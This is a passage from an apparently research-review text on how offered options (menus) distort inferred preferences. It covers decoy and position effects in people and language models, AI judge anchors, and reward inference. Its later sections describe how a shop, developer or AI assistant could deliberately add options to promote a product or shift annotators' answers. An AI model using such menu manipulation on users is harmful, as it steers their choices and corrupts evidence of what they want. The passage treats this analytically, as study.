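In both sets of travel data, the gain fell by at least two-thirds and was no longer significant (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). Confounding would produce this result even without a menu effect. However, because the compilers used traits to construct the menus, controlling for traits could also hide a real menu effect.

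In the Expedia data, controlling for traits made almost no difference to the gain. This could mean the menu effects are real, but the recorded traits were facts about the search, such as the number of children and the length of the stay, which hardly determine someone's taste in hotels. These facts may better predict which hotels Expedia showed, so Tomlinson and colleagues also tried weighting. There were far too many possible menus to treat separately, so they estimated each menu's probability from the average features of its hotels.

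Weighting greatly reduced the estimated dislike of high prices. If Expedia mostly shows people hotels that suit them, they can book the cheapest, and a model that doesn't correct for this will overestimate how much they care about price. Weighting also shrank the menu effects involving price, but did not remove them. The model fit much better after weighting, which Tomlinson and colleagues cite as evidence that the choices were more consistent with utility maximisation than they had seemed. This is weak evidence, because the weighted data represent choices from random menus, where more hotels would be obviously unsuitable, making the choice easier to predict.

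### When nobody recorded the traits

Without information about the people choosing, their menus can give clues to their preferences. Someone who is offered two romantic films probably likes romance. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the CDM can be derived by treating "was offered this item" as a trait of the person, so the same formula can describe either menu effects or differences between people. In data from an online shop, they grouped shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. This described the purchases better than a mixed logit whose groups were estimated from the purchases alone, but the method can predict new choices only for shoppers already in the data.

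Wang shows that counting choices across all menus can also help. In Wang's example, half the users of a food-delivery app prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. The app shows Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, to 90 percent of sushi lovers and 10 percent of pizza lovers. Aki gets 10 percent of the orders from users who don't see Chiyo and 90 percent from users who do. Its estimated gap over Bella Napoli is −2.20 in the first group and +2.20 in the second.

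Both restaurants are on every list, so anyone who orders from Aki or Bella Napoli has passed over the other. Each gets half of all orders, so half the users prefer each. In the pet example, 100 of the 160 people chose a dog, which gives the correct 5/8 without needing to know who the cat people are. When an answer is less certain, the method gives a range. For example, if everyone saw all three restaurants, Aki's share would be between 45 and 50 percent, because the 5 percent of users who ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo might have preferred Chiyo.

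Wang concludes from these figures that adding Chiyo cannot raise Aki's share. But the method assumes that each person has a fixed ranking, which rules out a decoy effect from the start. Even if Chiyo had made Aki more attractive, the same orders would have produced the same range. The method also estimates how many people prefer Aki, not how strongly they prefer it.

With data from several cities, an analyst can sometimes also recover the app's rule for choosing lists. Suppose a second city has 20 percent sushi lovers. In the first city, 5 percent of all users see the short list and order from Aki, and 45 percent see it and order from Bella Napoli. In the second, the figures are 2 and 72 percent. The only rule that fits both cities is to show the short list to 10 percent of sushi lovers and 90 percent of pizza lovers. This method works only if the app uses the same rule everywhere and bases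 it only on what it expects each user to order from the list. The analyst also needs at least as many cities as menu options, and tastes must differ enough between the cities.

### Options the person never considered

All these corrections assume that the analyst knows what each person could choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot gets this wrong. In one example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a taste for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

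Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the menu the robot assumes differs from the person's real menu, and by whether the real menu includes the best option. They tested each class in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their real menu, and the robot interpreted it as the best route on a different menu. The robot then inferred how the person felt about lava and about taking longer, and planned its own route. Regret is how much worse that route was, by the person's true reward, than the one the robot would have planned if it had known the real menu, so negative regret means the error helped.

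| Class | The menu the robot assumes | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only part of the real menu | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | The real menu plus other options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the real menu | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | The real menu plus other options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the real menu | No | 2.059 |

The peanut error falls in class B2. B3 is worse because the option the person chose can be the worst one on the menu the robot assumes. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a menu on which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes. Errors this severe were rare. Median regret was zero in every class, and the worst of the 24 runs in B3 accounted for about half of that class's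 total regret.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The person must choose the same option from either menu, and swapping the real and assumed menus must leave the probability of the pair unchanged. The swap turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the averages for A1 and A2 are mirror images. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced, because people often overlook options that were available but can't choose options that weren't.

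Freedman and colleagues tentatively advised assuming a large menu, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But the peanut error came from assuming too large a menu. They acknowledge that drawing menus at random is unrealistic, and their one test of a plausible human bias also went badly, with a regret of 0.67. In that test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square labelled "goal", while the robot assumed the person had also rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere.

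Later work examined wrong models of people more generally. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model can, in contrived cases, cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Under an assumption that rules out those cases, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. This bound doesn't help much with the peanuts, because the shopper always buys a packet that someone with those tastes would rarely buy according to the robot's model, so the error in the model is large. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. Two simulated people shared a goal but disagreed about whether a robot could move through walls, and the method recovered their common reward from either person's choices because its model of choice allowed for their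 beliefs.

### What inattention looks like in real data

Economists have measured the same error with real people. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from menus drawn at random from ten products. The students had a chance of receiving what they chose. More expensive products were more likely to appear. A logit model that assumed all ten products were always available estimated the value of a $5 saving at 0.27, compared with 0.87 when the model used the real menus. It also placed one product that rarely appeared 1.41 below the reference product, compared with 0.37 above it when the model used the real menus.

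Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also used only the choices and prices to estimate which products had been available. If people compare every option, raising the price of one by $100 should affect their choice between it and the rest as much as cutting the price of all the others by $100. If they overlook some options, the two effects generally differ. A model that used this asymmetry came much closer to the true price effect, with estimates of 0.79 to 0.98 for the same $5.

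They then applied the idea to American prescription drug insurance, where about 94 percent of the people in their sample kept the previous year's plan. A logit model that assumed everyone had compared all the plans implied that switching was as bad as losing $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced this to $287. On average, people seem to have considered about two plans a year, so much of what looked like a strong preference for their existing plan arose because they hadn't looked at the others. A study of car insurance, *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), similarly found that the deductibles chosen by more than three in four households made sense only if the households hadn't considered all the options.

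### An assistant that learns from its own shortlists

An AI assistant that picks options for its user and then learns from the user's choices could make both errors without intending to steer the user. Suppose an assistant offers two hotels, A and B, to a user who values them equally. Half the time the user books whichever is listed first, and the other half the user compares them. The assistant predicts that A is probably a better match and lists it first 80 percent of the time. The user then books A 65 percent of the time, and an assistant that assumes the user always compares both will estimate a preference gap of 0.62. If it then always lists A first, A's share of bookings rises to 75 percent and the estimated gap rises to 1.10.

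Randomising the order would correct the estimate for this user, but not for everyone. Another user also books the first hotel half the time, but otherwise compares the two and chooses A 80 percent of the time, a gap of 1.39. With the order randomised, this second user books A 65 percent of the time too, so the estimate is again 0.62, less than half the true gap.

The assistant can recover both gaps if it varies the order and records it. The first user books A 75 percent of the time when it is listed first and 25 percent when it is second. The second user does so 90 and 40 percent of the time. Both differences are 50 points, which means each user books without comparing half the time. In the remaining bookings, the first user chooses A 50 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. An assistant that always lists A first can't make this calculation.

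Confounding can arise even with a single user, because what someone wants varies between occasions. Suppose the assistant adds an expensive central hotel to the shortlist mainly for work trips, when the user already wants to be central. The user will then choose a cheaper central hotel more often when the expensive one is listed, which makes the expensive one look like a decoy. To correct for this, the assistant would need some work trips without the expensive hotel on the list and some holidays with it.

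Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that this kind of overlap can make reward models much less accurate. Users often write the prompts whose answers they judge, so what they want affects both the prompt and the verdict. In the dataset used, some prompts were ordinary requests, with answers judged for helpfulness, and others tried to provoke harmful answers, judged for harmlessness. Synthetic labels were added for ordinary requests judged for harmlessness and provocative prompts judged for helpfulness. When a user's goal completely determined the kind of prompt in the training data, all three reward models tested were right less than 55 percent of the time on these added combinations, even though they were given the goal, which a real assistant would usually have to infer. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the added combinations.

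Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference data through controlled experiments where possible. An assistant's developers are well placed to do this because they can set and record the probability of each shortlist, which Tomlinson and colleagues had to estimate for Expedia. Recording the options users saw but did not choose also helps. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) reports that using such records reduces the bias that recommender systems acquire from their own past suggestions.

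However, the more confident the assistant becomes, the less reason there is to show anything except its best guess. If it departs from its usual shortlist one time in twenty, 100 choices include about five from other shortlists, and weighting makes each of those count 19 times as much as an ordinary choice. The correction then depends on those five or so bookings. If the assistant never departs from its usual shortlist, there are no choices from other shortlists to weight.

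## AI systems as choosers: decoy candidates in hiring

Developers often use language models in place of people to measure preferences. GPT-4 made the choices in the Oppenheimer experiment, and GPT-4o mini made those for the descriptions of Paris. Models also judge answers for benchmarks and buy products for users. Developers and shops may treat these choices as evidence of what people want. If an added option changes the model's choice, it also changes that evidence, whether or not a person would have reacted the same way.

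### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as fair recruiters for six jobs: nurse, welder, house cleaner, software developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important. Both models have long been superseded, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

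| Candidate | Jobs requiring two kinds of experience | Jobs requiring a degree and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years and 6 years | PhD, 3 years |
| Competitor | 6 years and 3 years | Bachelor's, 6 years |
| Decoy | 2 years and 5 years | Master's, 2 years |

The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Because language models tend to favour options in certain positions or with certain letters, Valkanova and Yordanov repeated each choice with the candidates in all six possible orders. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly from the model and sampled 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

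Adding the decoy raised the target's average share for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, which violates regularity. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, but GPT-4 chose the target more often there too once the decoy had the same degree as the target.

The largest reported change came when GPT-4 was choosing a nurse and the prompt listed the decoy first, the competitor second and the target third. GPT-4 chose the target close to 0 percent of the time without the decoy and almost 100 percent of the time with it. If those shares were 2 and 98 percent, and the competitor received the rest, the estimated log-odds of choosing the target over the competitor rose from −3.89 to +3.89. The exact size of the change is uncertain because log-odds change very quickly near 0 and 100 percent.

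Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. Decoys generally helped the candidate they were meant to favor, whether the target or the competitor. Decoys worse than both of these candidates had little effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. For example, adding a candidate with 1 year of one kind of experience and 8 years of the other made the target the middle option and increased its share.

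With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two were the same gender, which the prompt indicated with "his" or "her". In two of the jobs, a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose a female target. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern. If most applicants for a job are men, a man is more likely than a woman to be listed beside a slightly weaker candidate of the same gender, so a decoy effect could look like a preference for men.

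One version of the prompt explained the decoy effect, gave an example and advised the recruiter to compare candidates in pairs and ignore dominated ones. On average, this warning did not significantly change the effect for either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. A test with six jobs could easily miss a moderate benefit.

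Other early studies found decoy effects outside hiring. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) found one in language models' choices between products, while studying whether instruction tuning and RLHF contribute to such biases. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) found that decoys also affected credibility ratings, across more topics and conditions for models than for people. Asking a model for ratings instead of choices therefore doesn't remove the problem if the model is shown several items together.

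### Separating decoys from order

An order effect occurs when swapping the positions of the same options changes which one is chosen. Adding a decoy can cause one, because the decoy may move another option to a different position. Showing the options in every order, as Valkanova and Yordanov did, keeps this from looking like a decoy effect once the results are averaged. But if the order effect is strong, averaging the choice shares across orders makes the utility gap look much smaller than it is.

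Suppose a model's true gap between A and B is 0.5, and listing an option first adds a fixed amount to its log-odds against the other.

| Advantage of being first | A's share when first | A's share when second | Average share | Gap estimated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 0.09 |

Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares would recover 0.5 in every row, but only if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A model that sometimes picks the first option without comparing, like the hotel guests in the previous section, requires the other correction.

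Order effects this large do occur. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, which corresponds to a gap of 2.8 between otherwise equal products. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose the product it viewed first. Among 30 human participants, the difference was 4 points and not significant. When the products had the same rating, most models favoured the one they viewed second.

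*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) compared position bias with susceptibility to decoys in a simulated market. When the simulated shopping agent had only a position bias, consumers' average benefit fell by 29 percent. When it was susceptible only to decoys, consumers lost almost nothing. However, Affonso had set the effect of position at roughly 8 to 10 times that of differences in quality and price, to match other measurements of shopping agents. The result shows how much a position bias of that size could harm consumers, but it doesn't measure how strongly decoys affect real models.

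### Newer models and a real third option

Few studies have directly tested decoys on newer models. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), Kevin Bösch, one of its co-authors, reported in 2025 that decoys systematically influence the product choices of agents that operate graphical interfaces. This suggests that the effect can persist when a model has to navigate a shop instead of answering with a letter.

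*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a preregistered test from October 2026, found a different pattern. It added options to the menus of a decision model called Jev, mostly in a task that involved sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Every kind of added option changed the log-odds between the correct topic and its main rival, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). An option resembling the rival took choices from it, moving the log-odds toward the correct topic by 0.10. This is a similarity effect, contrary to the study's prediction of an attraction effect. Near-copies had the largest influence, changing Jev's top choice for 15 percent of all messages and 31 percent of contested ones.

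These results are compatible with Bösch's, because the added topics resembled existing ones but weren't inferior versions of them on a list of attributes, and each message had a correct answer. The two studies suggest that the effect of a third option on a model depends on the task. The same is true of people, since decoys mostly affect their choices when the options are described by a few numbers.

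### The same menu with different cues

The larger studies of recent models mostly keep the set of options fixed and vary how the options are presented. They show how easily the estimated gap in preference between options can change, but they don't measure decoy effects.

In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product when ratings could differ, and 93 points more likely when ratings were equal. It therefore chose the cheaper product about 65 and 97 percent of the time, which correspond to gaps of 0.6 and 3.3 in log-odds. The two sets of choices involved different products, but both limited the price difference to 50 percent. Larger differences in price or rating had surprisingly little additional effect. Many of the models seemed to choose whichever product was better on one attribute, and to consider the next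 attribute only to break a tie. When a model chooses this way, we can learn from its choice frequencies which attribute comes first, but little about how much it values an improvement.

Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which may exaggerate this pattern. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token, the unit in which it produces text. For a single-token answer, the log-odds are divided by the temperature, so a 60/40 split at a temperature of 1 becomes about 98/2 at 0.1. This conversion isn't exact for the shopping agents, because they reasoned before choosing. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's o3 ran at 1 and was still 83 points more likely to choose the cheaper product when ratings were equal.

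The models also exaggerated users' stated preferences. When the prompt described the user as being on a tight budget, price largely determined the choice. When it described the user as valuing expert recommendations, the models almost always followed them. An analyst who inferred the user's preference strength from the agent's purchases would therefore find a very strong preference, even if the user had meant to express only a mild one.

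Halimeh and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each of 3,600 agents shopped for six groceries, choosing between two products each time. Some agents saw one product already selected, and others saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so agents would choose it 50 percent of the time if the treatment had no effect.

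Agents chose the preselected product about 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with high reasoning. The share choosing the labelled product rose from 96 to 98 percent. In log-odds, reasoning reduced the effect of preselection by 0.67 and increased that of the label by 0.54, so the two changes are closer in size than they are in percentage points. Relying more on the label may be reasonable, because customer satisfaction is evidence of quality. A preselected box provides much less evidence, but it still had a strong effect on most of the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, keeping the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it.

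Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time. With choices that consistent, the data put a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit, so any finite estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions.

People also respond to cues, so a developer might hope to correct a model's choices with a theory of human choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested this idea in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, using 12 models and about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. According to the theory tested, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price.

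All 12 models chose the better product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. But among the ten models whose sensitivity the researchers could measure, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes in sensitivity to price and quality. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of the cues. The researchers compared the models with a theory of human choice and earlier human studies, and did not ask people the same questions. Still, a model can reproduce the direction of a human context effect without the same change in how it weighs attributes, so a correction based on people could make the estimates worse.

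### The fixed opponent of an AI judge

Ranking AI models by having an AI judge compare the answers of every pair takes many comparisons, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare each model with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors, using five AI judges and 750 prompts, and compared the ranking from each anchor with one based on all pairs.

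With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking and disagreed with it on 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst was o3, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 disagreements. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. Changing the anchor could affect this correlation at least as much as changing the judge.

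The strongest and weakest models generally made the worst anchors. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. In a logit model, the anchor doesn't affect the true gap between two models, only how easily an analyst can measure it. If two models beat a middling anchor on 60 and 50 percent of prompts, the gap between them is 0.41. Against a much stronger anchor, the same gap could mean win rates of 5 and 3.4 percent. On 750 prompts, the difference falls from 75 wins to about 12, which chance could easily produce.

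More prompts would solve that problem if the judge followed one logit model. But earlier studies that Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite found that AI judges' preferences can form cycles, so different anchors can imply different rankings even without noise. In their data, the ranking with o3 as the anchor stayed well below the average in accuracy as the number of prompts grew. They recommend comparing all pairs when there are at most three models. For a larger leaderboard, they suggest choosing an anchor near the middle and reporting how often it separates the other models.

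### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, investigated what causes such cycles. They gave seven open-weight models repeated pairwise choices on four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

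If a model had one score per item plus independent noise of the same kind for each, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires, for example, that if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A beats C at least 70 percent of the time. Nearly all the models violated it by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

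Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On each choice, the model is assumed to use one of several sets of scores, drawn at random with fixed weights. For set k, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = a/2 + (1 − a) / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − θⱼ)])

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores in that set and a is the probability of choosing by a coin flip. Each set has its own a. The mixture predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single set of scores in most cases. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for many of the joke and population comparisons.

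The paper describes its first test as ruling out random utility models, but it uses the term only for models with independent, identically distributed noise. The mixture is a random utility model in the wider sense, because its weights and scores stay the same across menus. The results are therefore evidence against a single utility scale, but not against a stable mixture of scales. Since every choice was between two options, the results also don't show how a third option would affect the AI systems' choices.

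The separate orderings don't necessarily represent separate values, since the mixture model produced several orderings even in factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its orderings, with weights of 29 and 12 percent, and 41st in its main one. Denver is 19th among American cities. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce patterns resembling a mixture, and that no evidence outside the choices has confirmed that the orderings exist. In simulations, the method became less reliable with five orderings, so estimates near that number are less trustworthy.

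In human choices on the moral dilemmas, an ordering that protects children and pregnant women had a weight of 59 percent, while one that protects high-status people such as doctors and executives had 26 percent. Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which resembled the larger human group's. A developer who used the model to label data in place of people would get very consistent choices but lose the minority's view.

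### What a utility assigned to a model describes

A single gap is hard to interpret when there are several orderings. Like the pooled gap for cat people and dog people, it can predict the overall share without describing any one ordering.

Utility is measured relative to the noise in a model's choices, as it is for people, but a developer can change a model's noise by changing its temperature. For single-token answers, changing the temperature multiplies every gap in estimated utility by the same factor, so only the ratios of gaps stay the same, such as A's lead over B being twice B's lead over C. At a temperature of zero, even those ratios can't be recovered unless the developer can read the underlying probabilities.

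Reasoning settings and wording cause more trouble because they can change some gaps and not others. In the grocery experiment, more reasoning reduced the effect of preselecting a product on choices but increased the effect of a satisfaction label, so multiplying every gap by the same number could not convert one set of gaps into the other. A developer who assigns cardinal utilities to a model has to specify the model version, prompt, reasoning setting and temperature, as well as the menus.

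Models have one advantage over people as subjects because a developer can repeat the same choice hundreds of times from a fresh start, in every order and with every subset of the options. The developer can then check whether one set of utilities predicts choices on menus that weren't used to estimate it. If it does, the utilities are a useful summary of how that model chooses under those settings. Using them as estimates of human preference strength would still require comparing them with which options people pick and how strongly they prefer them.

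## Choosing the menu on purpose

Whoever decides which options people see has some control over how strong those people's preferences appear. In most cases so far, researchers used that control to run experiments, or nobody used it deliberately. A shop, a developer or an AI assistant with a stake in the result could use it on purpose, but would first have to work out which options to add.

### Searching for the right extras

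*Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) treats choosing the menu as a computing problem. Everyone in a group has the same few core options, and a controller can add any selection from a list of extras. The controller has learned from past choices how each type of person responds to every menu. The goal might be to make a particular core option the favourite of as many people as possible (promotion), or to make everyone's choice probabilities for the core options as similar as possible (agreement) or as different as possible (disagreement).

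If everyone follows the logit model, promotion can't work, because extras never change the ratio between two core options' choice probabilities. Promotion can work in models with context effects, but finding the best extras is NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof for the CDM, where options can raise or lower one another's utility, needs only one person and three core options. Suppose the controller wants to promote X, which has a utility of 1, over W at 10 and Y at −10. Each extra option the controller can add has a whole-number strength, which raises X by that amount and Y by twice as much, and doesn't affect W. Nobody picks the extras. X overtakes W only if the strengths add up to at least 10, and stays ahead of Y only if they add up to at most 10, so the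 total must be exactly 10. With extras of strength 3, 4, 7 and 8, the controller should add the 3 and the 7. With a long list of large numbers, finding a selection with an exact total is a classic hard problem.

Finding which options to add to a menu to minimize or maximize a group's disagreement is NP-hard even in the logit model, where added options don't change the utility gaps between existing ones. If two people can only choose X, they agree completely. If the menu gains a second option that both value equally, one person may choose X two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, because the first values X more. Whoever sets the menu can therefore make a group look united or divided without distorting anyone's estimated preference strength.

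Tomlinson and Benson find the hardness results encouraging because they make the best malicious menu hard to find. But the results give little protection to a single utility gap, such as one person's preference for A over B. Inflating that preference is a case of promotion with two core options and extras that affect everyone in the same way. This is easy in the CDM because the controller can add every extra that helps A more than B.

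Approximate methods also do well in harder cases. Tomlinson and Benson fitted a CDM to 97,009 insurance purchases. For every pair of the 24 policies, they then tried to promote the less popular one by adding extra options to the menu. According to the model, some set of extra options would succeed for 252 of the 276 pairs. A simple method that kept adding whichever option helped most failed in 37 percent of those 252 cases, while their own method nearly always succeeded. However, nobody tested the resulting menus on people. Each customer's menu in the data consisted of the policies they had viewed, so some of the fitted effects may reflect differences between customers.

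### Decoys in recommender systems

Recommender researchers have studied how to remove decoys and how to create them. Teppan and Felfernig (2009) worked on creating them in *Calculating Decoy Items in Utility-based Recommendation*. *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, a set of slides that cites related work by both researchers, lists a systematic "push" of chosen products as one use of decoys. The slides also suggest using decoy calculations to find which other products are hurting a product's sales.

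Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, describe a later method from Teppan and Felfernig for neutralising decoys. It scores each product twice, once by itself and once relative to the products shown with it. A difference between the two scores indicates a decoy effect, which the system can reduce by rearranging the list. A seller could use the same scores to find the arrangement that most helps a favoured product. The method also needs a score that doesn't depend on the menu, and we can't derive one from choices without adopting a convention.

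Practitioners often use decoys to drive demand, according to *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, but the evidence that this works in real shops is mixed. In *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021) tested decoys on a working flight aggregator. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest flight above its list of results. For some users, the researchers also highlighted a third flight, whose price and duration made it a decoy for one of these two.

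The analysis covered 146,851 searches from about 44,000 browsers. About 17 percent of users selected at least one flight, whether or not they saw a highlighted decoy. Users who saw a decoy selected its target and the rival flight at almost the same rate, around 2 percent each. The reported test implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.2 for the shift in log-odds, well below the 0.53 in the ventilator experiment. The decoy seemed to work for trips more than 28 days away, but this was one of 12 subgroups, so the result could easily be chance. The decoy flights were already in the full list of results, and highlighting an existing option may have less influence than adding a new one.

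Decoys also turn up without anyone planning them. Mo and colleagues searched for computer monitors every day for a month on Amazon's Japanese and Australian sites and on the Chinese site JD.com. On average, the top 100 results included about five rows with a decoy on each Amazon site and 11 on JD.com, and they saw no sign that the sites had placed the decoys intentionally. When 20 students chose from reconstructed rows, replacing the decoy with an ordinary monitor reduced choices of the target more than choices of its competitors. But the replacement was more attractive than the decoy and took choices from both the target and its competitors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoy effect.

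*Decoy Effects in a Massive Real-World Shopping Dataset* reports that shoppers were more likely to buy a wine when the store also stocked a similar but inferior one, although frequent shoppers were less sensitive to this. Stores choose their stock to suit their customers, which could explain part of the difference.

Nobody has shown a deployed AI system choosing menus in order to change how strong someone's preference appears. The flight experiment comes closest, because it used a working recommender to promote decoys on purpose. But the recommender chose the decoys by a rule the researchers wrote, and the decoys had no general effect.

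### Changing how annotators answer

Developers who collect preference data also write the question, train the annotators and decide what information to show them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether these decisions could make people answer the way a training algorithm assumes they do.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. They had already played the game and learned its scoring, in which each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. An algorithm that learns from such comparisons needs an assumption about what makes people prefer one clip to another. The most common assumption is partial return, the number of points earned during the clip. Another is regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A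 vehicle that drives away from the goal to pick up a coin may earn more points in the clip than one that heads straight for the goal, but its decisions are worse.

| What the researchers changed | Assumption they aimed for | People (changed, control) | Did answers fit it better? | Did the algorithm learn better scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
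| | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers toward partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had little effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with" to make them consider where the vehicle was likely to end up, but the only significant shift was toward regret. The significance tests appear to count every answer separately, so nine or ten people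 supply hundreds of observations, and the results for the smaller groups are less certain than they look.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such interventions improve measurement. When people's answers don't match an algorithm's assumption about how they choose, the algorithm learns with errors. Researchers can improve the assumption, or they can help people answer in the way it describes. They say the interventions change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments give this some support. They had taught everyone the scoring, so they could check what the algorithm learned against it, and in most cases it learned better with the interventions. They conclude that every training intervention helped, but their results show that teaching partial return made learning worse when people stayed in the same game.

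The main objection is that this check isn't available outside a game. When people judge a political answer or a poem, nobody knows the correct scoring, so a developer can't tell whether a new question has clarified the judges' values or replaced them. A good fit also stops being evidence for an assumption once annotators have learned to choose in line with it. For example, if a developer taught annotators to ignore dominated options, the estimated gaps might be the same on menus with and without decoys. It would then be hard to say whether the gaps reflected what the annotators wanted or how well they had followed instructions.

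There may also be no settled value for a menu to leave unchanged. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations don't reflect genuine preferences. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given very different scores to the same exchange with an AI. They judged that 25 cases involved no real preference and that in another 14 the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

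Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page where they wrote their explanation showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch in 91 percent of these cases. This shows that people don't reliably notice when someone changes their recorded choice, but they may still have had a reason for the original one, and some of their explanations fitted the answer they had first picked.

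Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using their methods to collect separate datasets under different assumptions, which avoids some of these objections. Preferences based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while preferences based on regret show that buying a ticket was a bad decision. A developer learns more by keeping the two datasets separate than by training everyone to answer in the same way.

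### A decoy in a negotiation

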